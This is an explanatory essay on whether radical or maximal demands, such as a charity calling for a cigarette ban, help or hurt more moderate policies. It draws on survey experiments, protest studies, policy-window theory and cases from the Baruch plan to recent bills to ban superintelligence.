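The United States had made a far larger demand in June 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect the rest. It would punish violators, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only after this system was working.

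Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out the controls. He would not give up the veto. Each government asked the other to disarm or open itself to inspection before taking the main risk itself. In December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council, and by 1948 the commission had given up.

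Bernard Baruch's 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy demanded more than it needed to. It grew out of a report by Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, which proposed international ownership but did not mention abolishing the UN Security Council veto over punishments for violations. Baruch added that condition despite Acheson's objections. This looks like a clear case of an ambitious opening demand causing an impasse, and some historians have treated it as one. Some also doubt that the US government wanted an agreement at all, since it tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

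But the Soviet government also objected to foreign ownership and intrusive inspection, which were in the milder version too. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. If he was determined to have one, no opening offer would have produced a deal, and the veto clause only gave him an excuse to refuse. The failed talks also didn't lead to a smaller agreement soon afterwards. The two governments first accepted a treaty limit on nuclear testing in 1963.

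The difference between 1946 and 1987 probably had more to do with what each Soviet leader faced if he refused than with the size of the demands. Stalin could refuse and still expect to have his own bomb within a few years, and Soviet scientists tested one in August 1949. If Gorbachev had refused, the American missiles would have stayed in Europe.

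## How extreme proposals change the public's view of moderate ones

A charity that never meets the minister can still affect the licensing bill by influencing voters, whom the minister has to face at elections. Hearing someone call for a ban on cigarette sales could change voters' opinion of shop licences in three ways.

In a *contrast effect*, licensing looks milder because voters compare it with the ban. This resembles anchoring in negotiation, but nobody has to make a counter-offer. In *guilt by association*, licensing looks more extreme because voters associate it with the ban. They may suspect that licensing is the first step towards a ban, which is true if the charity is sponsoring both. In a *backlash*, the call for a ban turns some voters against tobacco regulation in general.

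All three can happen at once to different people. If 5 per cent of voters warm to licensing and another 5 per cent turn against it, a poll will show no change, although the minister may hear much more from the second group.

### Policies on the same scale

Simonovits, a political scientist, tested the contrast effect in six survey experiments published in 2017. Participants read a moderate liberal policy and a moderate conservative one on the same issue, and some of them also read an extreme policy. Reason's *How Political Extremism Sways Presidential Elections and Public Policy* describes the options. On the US federal minimum wage, the moderate policies were to raise it to $10.10 or keep it at $7.25, and the extreme ones were to raise it to $15.10 or cut it to $5.10. Other surveys covered immigration, welfare and abortion. (By the time the results came out, California and New York had passed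 laws to reach $15.)

About 4,000 people took part. Those who saw an extreme policy rated the moderate policy on the same side as more centrist and became more likely to prefer it to the other side's moderate policy. *Reason* calls the effects relatively small. Simonovits found no sign that participants' own positions had changed, so the moderate policy gained support by seeming closer to the views they already held.

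In a hypothetical example, voters place tobacco policies on a scale from 0 (no regulation) to 100 (a total ban), with the current law at 20 and licensing at 70. A voter whose own position is 42 is 22 points from the current law and 28 from licensing, and therefore prefers the current law. After a charity calls for a ban, voters place licensing at 60. The same voter is now only 18 points from licensing and prefers it.

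Only voters near the halfway point between the two policies change sides. That point has moved from 45 to 40, so licensing would gain 5 per cent of voters if they were spread evenly along the scale. The halfway point always moves half as far as the perceived position of licensing, which is one reason to expect modest gains. A voter who already knew that some people want to ban cigarettes might not change where they place licensing on the scale.

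The same thing seems to happen in politics. *The Myth of the Overton Window*, an essay from the Center for New Liberalism, gives the example of the public option, a government health insurance plan that would compete with private ones. The idea was radical in the United States two decades earlier but looks moderate beside Medicare for All, which would put everyone on a government plan. The Center doubts that slogans contribute much to such shifts. It attributes a change in the immigration debate during Donald Trump's first term to evidence of cruelty at the border rather than to an activist's slogan. Health insurance also became more expensive over those two decades, which could have made the public option more attractive even if nobody had demanded anything larger.

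### Peaceful groups with radical demands

Voters usually hear about a proposal from a group that wants it, and they have opinions about the group. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the *radical flank effect*, the effect of a movement's more radical groups on support for its moderate ones. In most movements the groups with the largest demands also use the most disruptive tactics, so the researchers varied demands and tactics separately.

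The two online experiments had 2,772 participants in all. In the first, each participant read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms and less meat-eating, or a complete end to the use of animals for food. The group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it. The second experiment followed the same plan with climate groups. The first climate group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year, and it either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

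Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments (*p* = 0.019 and *p* = 0.005). People saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more. Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment (*p* = 0.717 and *p* = 0.707). In the first experiment, people identified more with the moderate group when the other group's demand was radical, but in the second, the demand made no significant difference to any of the measures concerning the moderate group.

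The radical demand also greatly reduced support for the group that made it. In the animal rights experiment, average support for that group was 4.46 with the moderate demand and 2.53 with the radical one, a drop of about 1.1 standard deviations. Radical tactics reduced support less, from 3.94 to 2.99.

This looks bad for the tobacco charity, which would demand a ban through reports and press conferences. It would face the drawbacks of a radical demand without using the shocking tactics, such as displays of blood and entrails, that seem to help the moderates. But the averages for the moderate group need a closer look.

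| The other group | Support for the moderate group, animal rights | Support for the moderate group, climate |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, moderate demand | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Peaceful, radical demand | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demand | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical demand | 5.17 | 72.8 |

The charity belongs in the second row. In both experiments the moderate group did slightly better in that row than in the first, by 0.13 and 0.06 standard deviations, but either difference could easily be due to chance. If the four sets of participants were about equal in size, combining the two experiments gives a gain of 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.19. These figures are consistent with a peaceful radical demand having either no effect or a small contrast effect, whereas Simpson and colleagues conclude that tactics matter for flank effects and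 agendas do not. A large loss for the moderates looks unlikely, at least in the minutes after people read about both groups.

### Reconciling the two sets of experiments

Simonovits found that extreme policies help moderate ones, while Simpson and colleagues found no reliable help from extreme demands. The two sets of experiments tested different things, so their results contradict each other less than they seem to.

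People may need two demands of the same kind to see a contrast between them. Simonovits asked people to judge policies on a single scale, where $10.10 is plainly less than $15.10. Simpson and colleagues asked about support for organisations. Their moderate climate group educated the public, lobbied governments and trained local communities, so readers had no figure or deadline from that group to compare with "within a year".

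The experiments also made different comparisons. Simonovits added an extreme option for some people and left it out for others. In the other experiments, everyone read about two groups. The second was moderate and the first was either radical or moderate, but even a moderate first group might have affected how people saw the second. Readers also saw a smaller gap between the demands than between the tactics. In the climate experiment, ratings of how radical the first group was differed by 26 points between the two demands and 46 points between the two kinds of tactics.

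Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public also treats a group's tactics as better evidence about it than its mission statement, because throwing stones is an action and a mission statement is only words. On this view, a call for a ban should make licensing look milder as a policy without much improving the reputation of the organisations that back licensing. This is my best reading of how two literatures that don't quite overlap apply to tobacco, and an experiment could test it by giving the moderate group a specific bill to support.

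Both designs make contrast more likely, because participants met the extreme version and the moderate one within minutes of each other and could easily compare them. Simpson and colleagues point out that with more time in between, people might instead carry their dislike of the radical group over to the moderate one. Opponents could also encourage this by insisting the two groups are the same.

Even a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would raise public support for a bill only from 50 per cent to just under 54, if support followed a bell curve. These experiments do not show how much that would raise the bill's chance of passing.

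### What radical tactics do for moderates

Most later research has studied tactics, so it is only indirectly relevant to large demands. But it shows that even the better-supported contrast effect is unstable.

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) gave 485 people in Britain a made-up news story about students protesting against a cut in green food at university events. Support for a peaceful group was half a standard deviation higher when the other group in the story was violent. In a second study, with 455 Americans and a campaign against fracking, the difference was only 0.16 standard deviations and could have been chance. Only people who sympathised with environmentalism supported the peaceful group more when the other group was violent, but the difference between them and other readers was not statistically clear. Presenting the violent group alongside a peaceful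 one reduced support for the violent group.

*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the first study with 127 Americans and found a difference of 0.03. The sample was too small to rule out an effect as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found, but the result makes half a standard deviation look too high for this population.

The largest experiment found that none of the extreme protests it tested increased support for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a survey of 8,001 French citizens, who either read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. With that many participants, an effect of 0.14 should have been fairly easy to detect.

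What the moderates say about the radicals may explain some of the disagreement. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, found that a radical group helped a moderate one only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from it. Average support for moderates who distanced themselves was 4.60 when the other group was radical and 3.72 when it was not. Moderates who endorsed the radicals gained almost no extra support. The experiment did not test moderates who stayed silent, as the moderates in the American experiments did.

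A charity that sincerely wants to ban cigarettes can't use this method, because it would have to tell voters that people who want a ban are going too far. A separate health organisation that favours licensing and opposes a ban could say that honestly, and would probably gain more from the charity's campaign than the charity would.

### Radical groups in real movements

The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", looked for it in the accounts of the American civil rights movement. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), Haines studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* summarises the result: as more radical Black organisations became active, white donors gave more to moderate ones such as the NAACP, and Haines found no "white backlash"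 in the funding. (The summary counts Martin Luther King's organisation among the radicals, which shows how much the label depends on the comparison.)

Donations are a good measure of support because they cost the donor money. But donors were already sympathetic, so donation records would miss any backlash among white Southerners who hated the whole movement and weren't giving to it. The radical organisations also differed from the moderate ones in demands and tactics, and it is impossible to tell from the records which difference influenced donors. The moderates were helping to win major laws in those years, which could have attracted donations anyway.

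Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, knew in advance that the climate group Just Stop Oil would spend a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, the motorway around London. It surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after, which made it easier to tell whether the protest had changed their views. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth (*p* = 0.007). Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) later published the survey in *Nature Sustainability*.

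The effect was tiny. Each additional point of awareness of Just Stop Oil went with 0.09 points more support for the moderate group, and awareness rose by an average of 0.21 points. Taken at face value, that accounts for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support. A United Nations climate conference was taking place at the same time, and people who follow the news closely would have heard more about both the conference and Just Stop Oil. The survey also asked about the two groups side by side, which may have sharpened the contrast between them. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with slightly lower support for climate policies, though this could have been chance.

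Just Stop Oil is also nearly the opposite of the tobacco charity. Its methods were disruptive, but its main demand was that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. The Labour Party adopted that policy for North Sea oil and gas, and it then became government policy. The survey therefore can't show what effect a peaceful group with an extreme demand would have.

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from Germany over a longer period. The researchers used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments by their attitude to Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised demonstrations. They then examined how that attitude changed after coverage of Last Generation, whose members blocked roads and committed acts of vandalism. Since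 attitudes might have changed without any radicals, they compared this with the change after coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

| Reader comments in | Odds of a more favourable comment, per 10 recent articles on Last Generation | Per 10 recent articles on Fridays for Future |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | +7% | −10% |
| Right-leaning outlets | −5% | +4% |

Over a 30-day window, readers of left-leaning outlets reacted in line with the contrast effect, while readers of right-leaning outlets reacted in line with guilt by association. In the news articles, whatever the outlet's politics, coverage was more favourable to the moderates after stories about Last Generation than after stories about Fridays for Future. This was because articles became less favourable after a run of stories about Fridays for Future but changed little after stories about Last Generation.

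None of the gains lasted. Over the whole period, comments in left-leaning outlets became 14 per cent more favourable to Fridays for Future for every 100 articles about that group, but only 7 per cent more favourable for every 100 about Last Generation. People who comment on news sites are unusually argumentative, and other events in German politics during those years may also have affected the comments. Still, a contrast that helps for a month is most useful to a bill due for a vote that month, so the charity would have to time its call for a ban to match.

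### The divestment campaign

The campaign to persuade universities to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies is a better match for the charity's position, because the demand was radical and most of the campaigning was peaceful. The writer Bill McKibben and the climate group 350.org launched it in the United States in 2012. Selling shares would not by itself have reduced emissions, but the demand implied that no decent institution should invest in oil companies.

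Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (2017) traced which ideas appeared together in American news coverage of climate change as the campaign for fossil fuel divestment grew. Divestment made limited headway in the debate, but older liberal proposals that had been marginal, such as a carbon tax, gained attention and legitimacy. Dasch and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a radical flank can help a movement.

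The tobacco charity would hope for roughly this result, with the ban in place of divestment and licensing in place of the carbon tax. However, the finding concerns only what journalists and the people they quoted talked about, and the United States still has no federal carbon tax. It is also impossible to know what would have happened without McKibben. Large climate marches, new federal rules on power stations and the negotiations for the Paris Agreement all fell in the same few years, and any of them could have brought carbon taxes back into the news. The case is good evidence that an extreme proposal and a milder one can gain attention together, but weaker evidence that the extreme one caused the increased attention to the milder one.

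### Backlash or older opposition?

Showing a backlash requires evidence that the campaign increased opposition, because most opponents may have felt that way all along. Suppose polls find that 25 per cent of voters opposed any new tobacco law before the charity's campaign and 30 per cent did afterwards, a rise of 5 points. If opposition also rose by 4 points in a similar state where nobody mentioned a ban, the campaign's backlash was about 1 point.

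Bishin and colleagues (2016) looked for backlash of this kind against gay rights in the United States. They ran online experiments in which people read about advances in gay rights, and they compared attitudes before and after the Supreme Court's rulings on same-sex marriage in June 2013. They found no backlash in the general public or among the people most likely to react badly, such as members of groups that tend to dislike gay people. Those people were already hostile, and the news left their hostility about the same.

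Opponents can organise, however, even when public attitudes don't change. After the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in favour of same-sex marriage in 2003, thirteen states banned it in their constitutions during 2004. Most voters in those states already opposed same-sex marriage, but the ruling gave their leaders a reason to put the question on the ballot. A survey would have shown little change in attitudes, even though the bans changed a great deal for same-sex couples. Historians face a similar problem with the Southern reaction to the abolitionists, since slaveholders were already hostile to abolition.

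Three rounds of polling around Just Stop Oil's first protests in April 2022 found no backlash, according to *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss*. The last round took place less than three weeks after the protests began, so it would have missed a reaction that took longer to develop.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) covers the group's whole three-year campaign. Only 16 per cent of the public viewed the group favourably, but concern about climate change stayed high. Opinion temporarily shifted against the group's demand for a ban on new oil and gas licences. In May 2023, more people supported the ban than opposed it, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. By February 2025, the balance had returned to about where it started.

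The change came mainly from people who had voted Conservative, at a time when the Conservative government was arguing that new licences would reduce dependence on Russia. Berglund and colleagues think these arguments are a likelier cause than a backlash against the protests, although the protests were very prominent in those months. They reason that people can't easily turn against a demand they have never heard of, and in a small survey in late July 2023, only 17 of 250 people could give a reasonably accurate account of what Just Stop Oil wanted. However, ministers did use the protesters in their arguments, and one called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". If that line persuaded anyone, the group contributed to the shift even if those voters never learned its demand.

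Tougher policing of protest also had public support before Just Stop Oil existed. In February 2022, 63 per cent of the public backed plans to criminalise tactics such as blocking roads. But the government cited the group to justify new laws, and people have been more willing to support harsh sentences when pollsters name Just Stop Oil than when they ask about disruptive protest in general. The group may therefore have helped turn existing support for punishing protesters into law.

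Experiments give clearer evidence of backlash, but their results conflict. In the French survey, extreme protests lowered support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme protests lowered it further. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protests turned people against the activists but not against the wider movement. Those samples were small enough to miss a modest effect, so the French result deserves more weight. However, it concerns vandalism and blockades, and may not apply to proposals that disrupt no one, such as a report calling for a cigarette ban.

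### "Defund the police"

The most famous recent demand alleged to have caused a backlash is "defund the police". Many protesters called on cities to do this after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Some meant abolishing police forces, and others meant moving part of police budgets to services such as mental health care.

The slogan was unpopular from the start. In an ABC News/Ipsos poll that June, 34 per cent of Americans supported the movement to defund the police and 64 per cent opposed it. Milder wording did better in a Gallup poll that summer, in which 47 per cent favoured cutting police budgets and moving the money to social programmes, while 15 per cent favoured abolishing police departments. The two polls asked different questions, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the slogan reduced support for the policy.

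Public opinion moved further against cutting police budgets after the slogan "defund the police" spread in 2020. In June 2020, the Pew Research Center found that 25 per cent of Americans wanted less spending on police in their area and 31 per cent wanted more. By September 2021, 15 per cent wanted less and 47 per cent wanted more. Opponents of cuts already outnumbered supporters when the slogan was new, so backlash can explain at most the change since then. Fear of crime is a strong rival explanation for that change, because murders in the United States rose by almost 30 per cent in 2020, and people who fear crime tend to want more police regardless of what activists say.

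Some Democratic politicians blamed the slogan for the seats their party lost in the House of Representatives that November. One election isn't enough to separate the slogan's effect from those of the pandemic, the economy and Donald Trump's presence on the ballot. In Minneapolis, 56 per cent of voters in 2021 rejected a plan to replace the police department with a department of public safety. Because that plan was the extreme proposal, its defeat is little evidence of how the slogan affected smaller ones.

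The US Senate talks on a more modest police reform bill are more telling. When they collapsed in September 2021, Tim Scott, the lead Republican negotiator, said that Democrats had wanted to cut police funding. Cory Booker, the lead Democrat, denied it, and two large police organisations said that no draft had ever proposed defunding the police. The negotiators also disagreed about other things, including how easily citizens should be able to sue officers, so the bill might have failed anyway. But the slogan "defund the police" had made Scott's accusation easy to believe. A tobacco company could make a similar accusation about shop licences, with better grounds, because the charity behind them really would want a ban.

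## How rejected proposals come to be adopted later

A call for a cigarette ban that changes nobody's vote this year could still matter in ten years if a government that wants to act on tobacco is looking for a plan. An opportunity would have to arise, and somebody in power would then have to choose the ban over the other options.

### Windows and crises

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of such opportunities in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In the late 1970s he carried out 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded from them that governments rarely start with a problem and then search for a solution. Problems, policies and politics develop mostly independently of one another. An accident or a new statistic makes officials notice a problem. Meanwhile, specialists work out policies,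 often years before anyone in power wants them, and elections change who is in power. When officials feel pressure to deal with a problem and the political mood is favourable, a policy window opens. A policy that is ready can then pass if someone connects it to the problem before the window closes.

In the years before an idea has a chance of being adopted, advocates make it familiar by giving speeches, publishing papers and introducing bills that they expect to fail. Kingdon called this "softening up". But familiarity isn't enough. Kingdon found that ideas survived among specialists if they looked workable, fitted the specialists' values and seemed likely to get past budget limits and public opinion later. Maximal proposals start at a disadvantage because the public often opposes them.

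Milton Friedman made a similar claim more bluntly in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do in the crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". His own best example was conscription. He had opposed the peacetime draft in the book's first edition in 1962. The Vietnam War made the draft deeply unpopular, and Richard Nixon promised during the 1968 campaign to end it. Nixon appointed a commission that included Friedman, and in 1970 it recommended an all-volunteer force. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973.

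The claim that "only a crisis" brings change is too strong, because some of Kingdon's windows open on a schedule, for instance when a law expires and Congress has to renew it. Friedman's claim also gives no reason to expect a crisis to favour the right side, because opponents have proposals ready too. If cigarette smuggling surged, the charity might propose a ban and the tobacco companies a tax cut, and the tax cut might well win.

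### What preparation adds

The chance that a waiting proposal passes is a product:

> Chance of adoption = chance that a window opens × chance of adoption if one does

Advocates can seldom do much about whether a window opens, but by preparing they can improve the chance that their proposal passes if one does. The charity's earlier figure for the ban, a 0.10 per cent chance each year, could be the product of a 5 per cent chance of a window and a 2 per cent chance that the legislature would use it for a ban. Suppose a fully drafted bill, with costings and an enforcement plan, would double the 2 per cent to 4. The table shows the effect over twenty years, with the ban worth 1,000 units as before.

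| Chance of a window each year | Ban passes within 20 years, no plan ready | Ban passes within 20 years, plan ready | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4 units |
| 5% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 19 units |
| 10% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 38 units |

Even the smallest gain is larger than the 1.5 units that the charity expected from a year of campaigning for licensing. However, the figures overstate the value of preparation because they are based on the assumptions that the plan stays usable for twenty years and that nobody else would have written one. If the plan went out of date after five years, the gain in the middle row would fall from 19 units to 5. If there was also a 70 per cent chance that another group would have had an equally good plan ready, the gain would fall to 1.5 units. This equals the expected gain from the licensing campaign, but writing the plan might take a few weeks instead of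 a year.

The doubling is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the plan raised the chance of adoption within a window from 2 to only 2.1 per cent, twenty years would yield about 1 unit. The plan probably matters most when windows are short, because a government with six months to act can't adopt a ban that takes a year to draft.

It is also hard to estimate how often windows open, because people tend to recognise one only when a proposal is adopted. Anyone using the formula has to decide beforehand what counts as a window, such as a change of government or a scandal that forces a minister to resign, and then include the cases where no proposal was adopted.

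### Failed bills inside successful ones

Some proposals become law soon after they seem to have failed. Abraham Ribicoff, a junior US senator, introduced a bill to strengthen federal control of car safety, but it stalled in committee despite having twelve co-sponsors. Public concern grew after Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. Early the next year, the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, introduced his own car safety bill, which used much of Ribicoff's language, and got it passed into law.

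In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Casas, Denny and Wilkerson measured how often this happens, using software similar to a plagiarism detector to find "hitchhikers", bills that became law as provisions of other bills. Their summary of the results, LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* (2018), reports that about half of the bills that became law over two decades did so as hitchhikers. Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical Congress, and about 300 become law. If those 300 are the bills that passed on their own, hitchhikers roughly double the success rate, from 3 to 6 per cent. The search covered only complete bills within the same Congress, so it missed single provisions and any text that came back years later.

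The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, shows how hitchhiking, in which proposals from failed bills become law as part of another bill, works when a policy window opens. Researchers compared every section of the act's 900-page final text with every section of the bills that had failed in the same Congress and found hundreds of connections. Some of the provisions came from Republicans, although no Republican voted for the act. Both parties had worked for years in committee on one provision, to make nursing homes more transparent, but it needed a larger bill to carry it and became law as part of the act.

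More bills now become law as part of other measures. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) tracks Senate bills that got past committee. In the Congress of 2017 to 2019, 36 of them, or 7 per cent, became law inside other measures. Four years later the number was 102, or 18 per cent. State legislatures do this too. Inside Investigator reports that in Connecticut's 2024 sessions, legislators put the contents of at least 122 bills that had stalled in committee into 33 other bills. Each of the stalled bills had already been fully drafted and had a public hearing, which is the kind of preparation the charity could do for a ban.

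But a cigarette ban would be unlikely to pass as a hitchhiker inside a larger bill. Casas and colleagues suggest that hitchhikers probably benefit from being hard to see, because legislators can then judge them on their merits instead of on what they mean for the parties. Legislators would notice a section abolishing a major industry even in a 900-page bill, where one on nursing homes could pass unnoticed. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz studied 1,007 bills, including many that died in committee, and found that moderate proposals advanced further than partisan ones. Effective lawmakers made proposals close to the middle of the chamber even when they would have preferred something else. The charity's licensing bill could easily become law as part of a budget, but a ban is likely to contribute at most a clause or two, perhaps on inspections.

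### After a narrow defeat

The economist Zachary Freitas-Groff traced what happened over decades to more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900. Every vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Chance largely decides votes this close, so the policies that barely passed should otherwise resemble those that barely failed. Any later difference between the two groups is then an effect of the vote itself.

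A century later, just under 80 per cent of the narrowly passed policies were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of the narrowly failed ones. Most of the failed policies that were later adopted passed within the first few years or decades, after which the share in force levelled off.

Advocates of rejected proposals can take some comfort from the 40 per cent, but the other 60 per cent are a reason to doubt that a good idea will pass eventually. Those policies had the support of nearly half the voters, and most were still not law a hundred years later. Freitas-Groff argues that interest in a policy peaks around the vote and then fades, so the result stands because few people care enough to reopen the question. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds to suit the result.

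Persistence is valuable because a small number of people can reopen a question that everyone else has forgotten. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, compared places that narrowly rejected local measures to preserve land with places that narrowly approved them. The places that rejected a measure later held about 0.5 more referendums and passed about 0.28 more, or roughly one extra victory for every four narrow defeats. Advocates who tried again did not revise their proposals in any consistent way, but voters seemed to respond well to revisions.

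All of these policies had a realistic chance of passing. A measure that wins 49 per cent of the vote needs only slightly more support, whereas a ban with 8 supporters in a chamber of 100 would need a chamber with very different members. Freitas-Groff also found a similar pattern in states that require more than a simple majority, but this extends the finding to policies with more support than usual, and the study has no comparable evidence on policies with far less.

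His smaller sample of legislation in the US Congress is closer to the charity's situation, because legislators, unlike referendum voters, can amend a proposal. Policies that failed in Congress often did pass later, in a weaker form. Taxes showed a similar pattern. An advocate who sincerely wants a maximal proposal may therefore see only a smaller version adopted later.

### The 1.5 °C limit

In December 2009, governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a climate agreement. Most large economies were prepared to name a limit for global warming of 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. The Alliance of Small Island States, whose members include countries only a few metres above sea level, demanded 1.5 °C, with the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". Large emitters, including China and Saudi Arabia, resisted, and the Copenhagen Accord named 2 °C.

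The island states did get a promise to review the goal by 2015 and to consider 1.5 °C when doing so, which gave them a policy window with a known date. Governments confirmed the review at Cancún the following year, and scientists and negotiators then spent two years on it. Their May 2015 report concluded that 2 °C of warming would not be safe and that countries should treat it as an upper limit. At the Paris conference that December, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, helped organise a coalition of rich and poor countries behind a stronger goal. The Paris Agreement committed its parties to keep warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

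Six years is quick for a demand that large countries had refused. But agreeing had also become easier, because the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target, so a government could accept 1.5 °C without promising any particular cut. Island states had long wanted liability and compensation for climate damage, but in the same negotiations rich countries secured a statement that the agreement's article on such damage provides no basis for either.

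As a limit on warming, the 1.5 °C clause has failed or soon will. According to the World Meteorological Organization, 2024 was about 1.55 °C warmer than pre-industrial times, the first calendar year above 1.5 °C. One hot year does not breach the limit, which refers to an average over many years, but that average is also nearing 1.5 °C. In late 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme projected about 2.8 °C of warming this century under existing policies.

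The 1.5 °C clause in the Paris Agreement has still had effects. The Paris conference asked the UN's climate science panel for a report on 1.5 °C. The report, published in 2018, found that meeting the limit would require net zero carbon dioxide emissions worldwide by about 2050. The British government asked its advisers what this meant for Britain, and in June 2019 Parliament replaced its target of an 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050 with net zero. Each step from the clause to the British law can be traced, unlike in most claimed cases of a proposal shifting the Overton window.

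The clause's contribution to the wider progress is much less clear. At the time of Paris, the UN programme projected warming of between 3 and 3.5 °C, so the outlook has improved by up to 0.7 °C. Solar panels and batteries became far cheaper in those years, and governments would have had a 2 °C goal even without the clause. If the clause accounted for even a twentieth of the improvement, it lowered projected warming by up to 0.035 °C. That is a large benefit from a few words in a treaty, though it would help a country about to lose its coast very little.

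New Zealand's tobacco policy followed a similar course. In 2011 the government adopted the goal of making the country essentially smoke-free by 2025, but didn't attach a ban. The generational ban of 2022 was part of a plan for reaching that goal. A charity that can't get a ban might therefore ask for a target and a date for reviewing it, although a minister can also use a target as an easy way to end the discussion.

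### Proposals to ban superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Some researchers wanted a much longer halt. Holly Elmore, who began organising the campaign group PauseAI US that year, asked AI safety experts in Berkeley what they thought. She recalls in *Overton window shift amnesia* that they called a pause all but impossible, technically and politically. Polls showed public support for the idea, but the experts replied that few people cared much about it, and that talk of extinction was too "weird" for a mass movement.

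By 2026 politicians were asking for more than a six-month pause. In January a peer in the House of Lords urged the British government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and to seek an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses human abilities, though bills define it in different ways. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit it. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government refused.

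Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress.

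Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and these very rarely pass, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains. The American bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill's prospects have improved because Democrats won control of Congress in November. Birenbaum (2026) reports in *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* that Casar will again lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet the incoming speaker every week. But Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, notes that moderate Democrats may not support the bill, and President Trump, who can veto it, has resisted calls for more oversight.

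The two bills show that elected politicians can now publicly call for a ban and keep their positions, which is what the Overton window is supposed to measure. They are little evidence of how close a ban is, because introducing a bill is easy.

#### Campaigners or events?

Elmore lists other signs of change over the three years. Americans now rank the danger from AI above abortion or guns as an issue. Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, has called the risk of extinction from AI the most urgent national priority. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's most advanced models, which Elmore calls a partial pause. The models were available again on 1 July, Lawfare reported in October. Elmore argues that people quickly forget they ever found an idea unthinkable, so they underestimate how far opinion can move.

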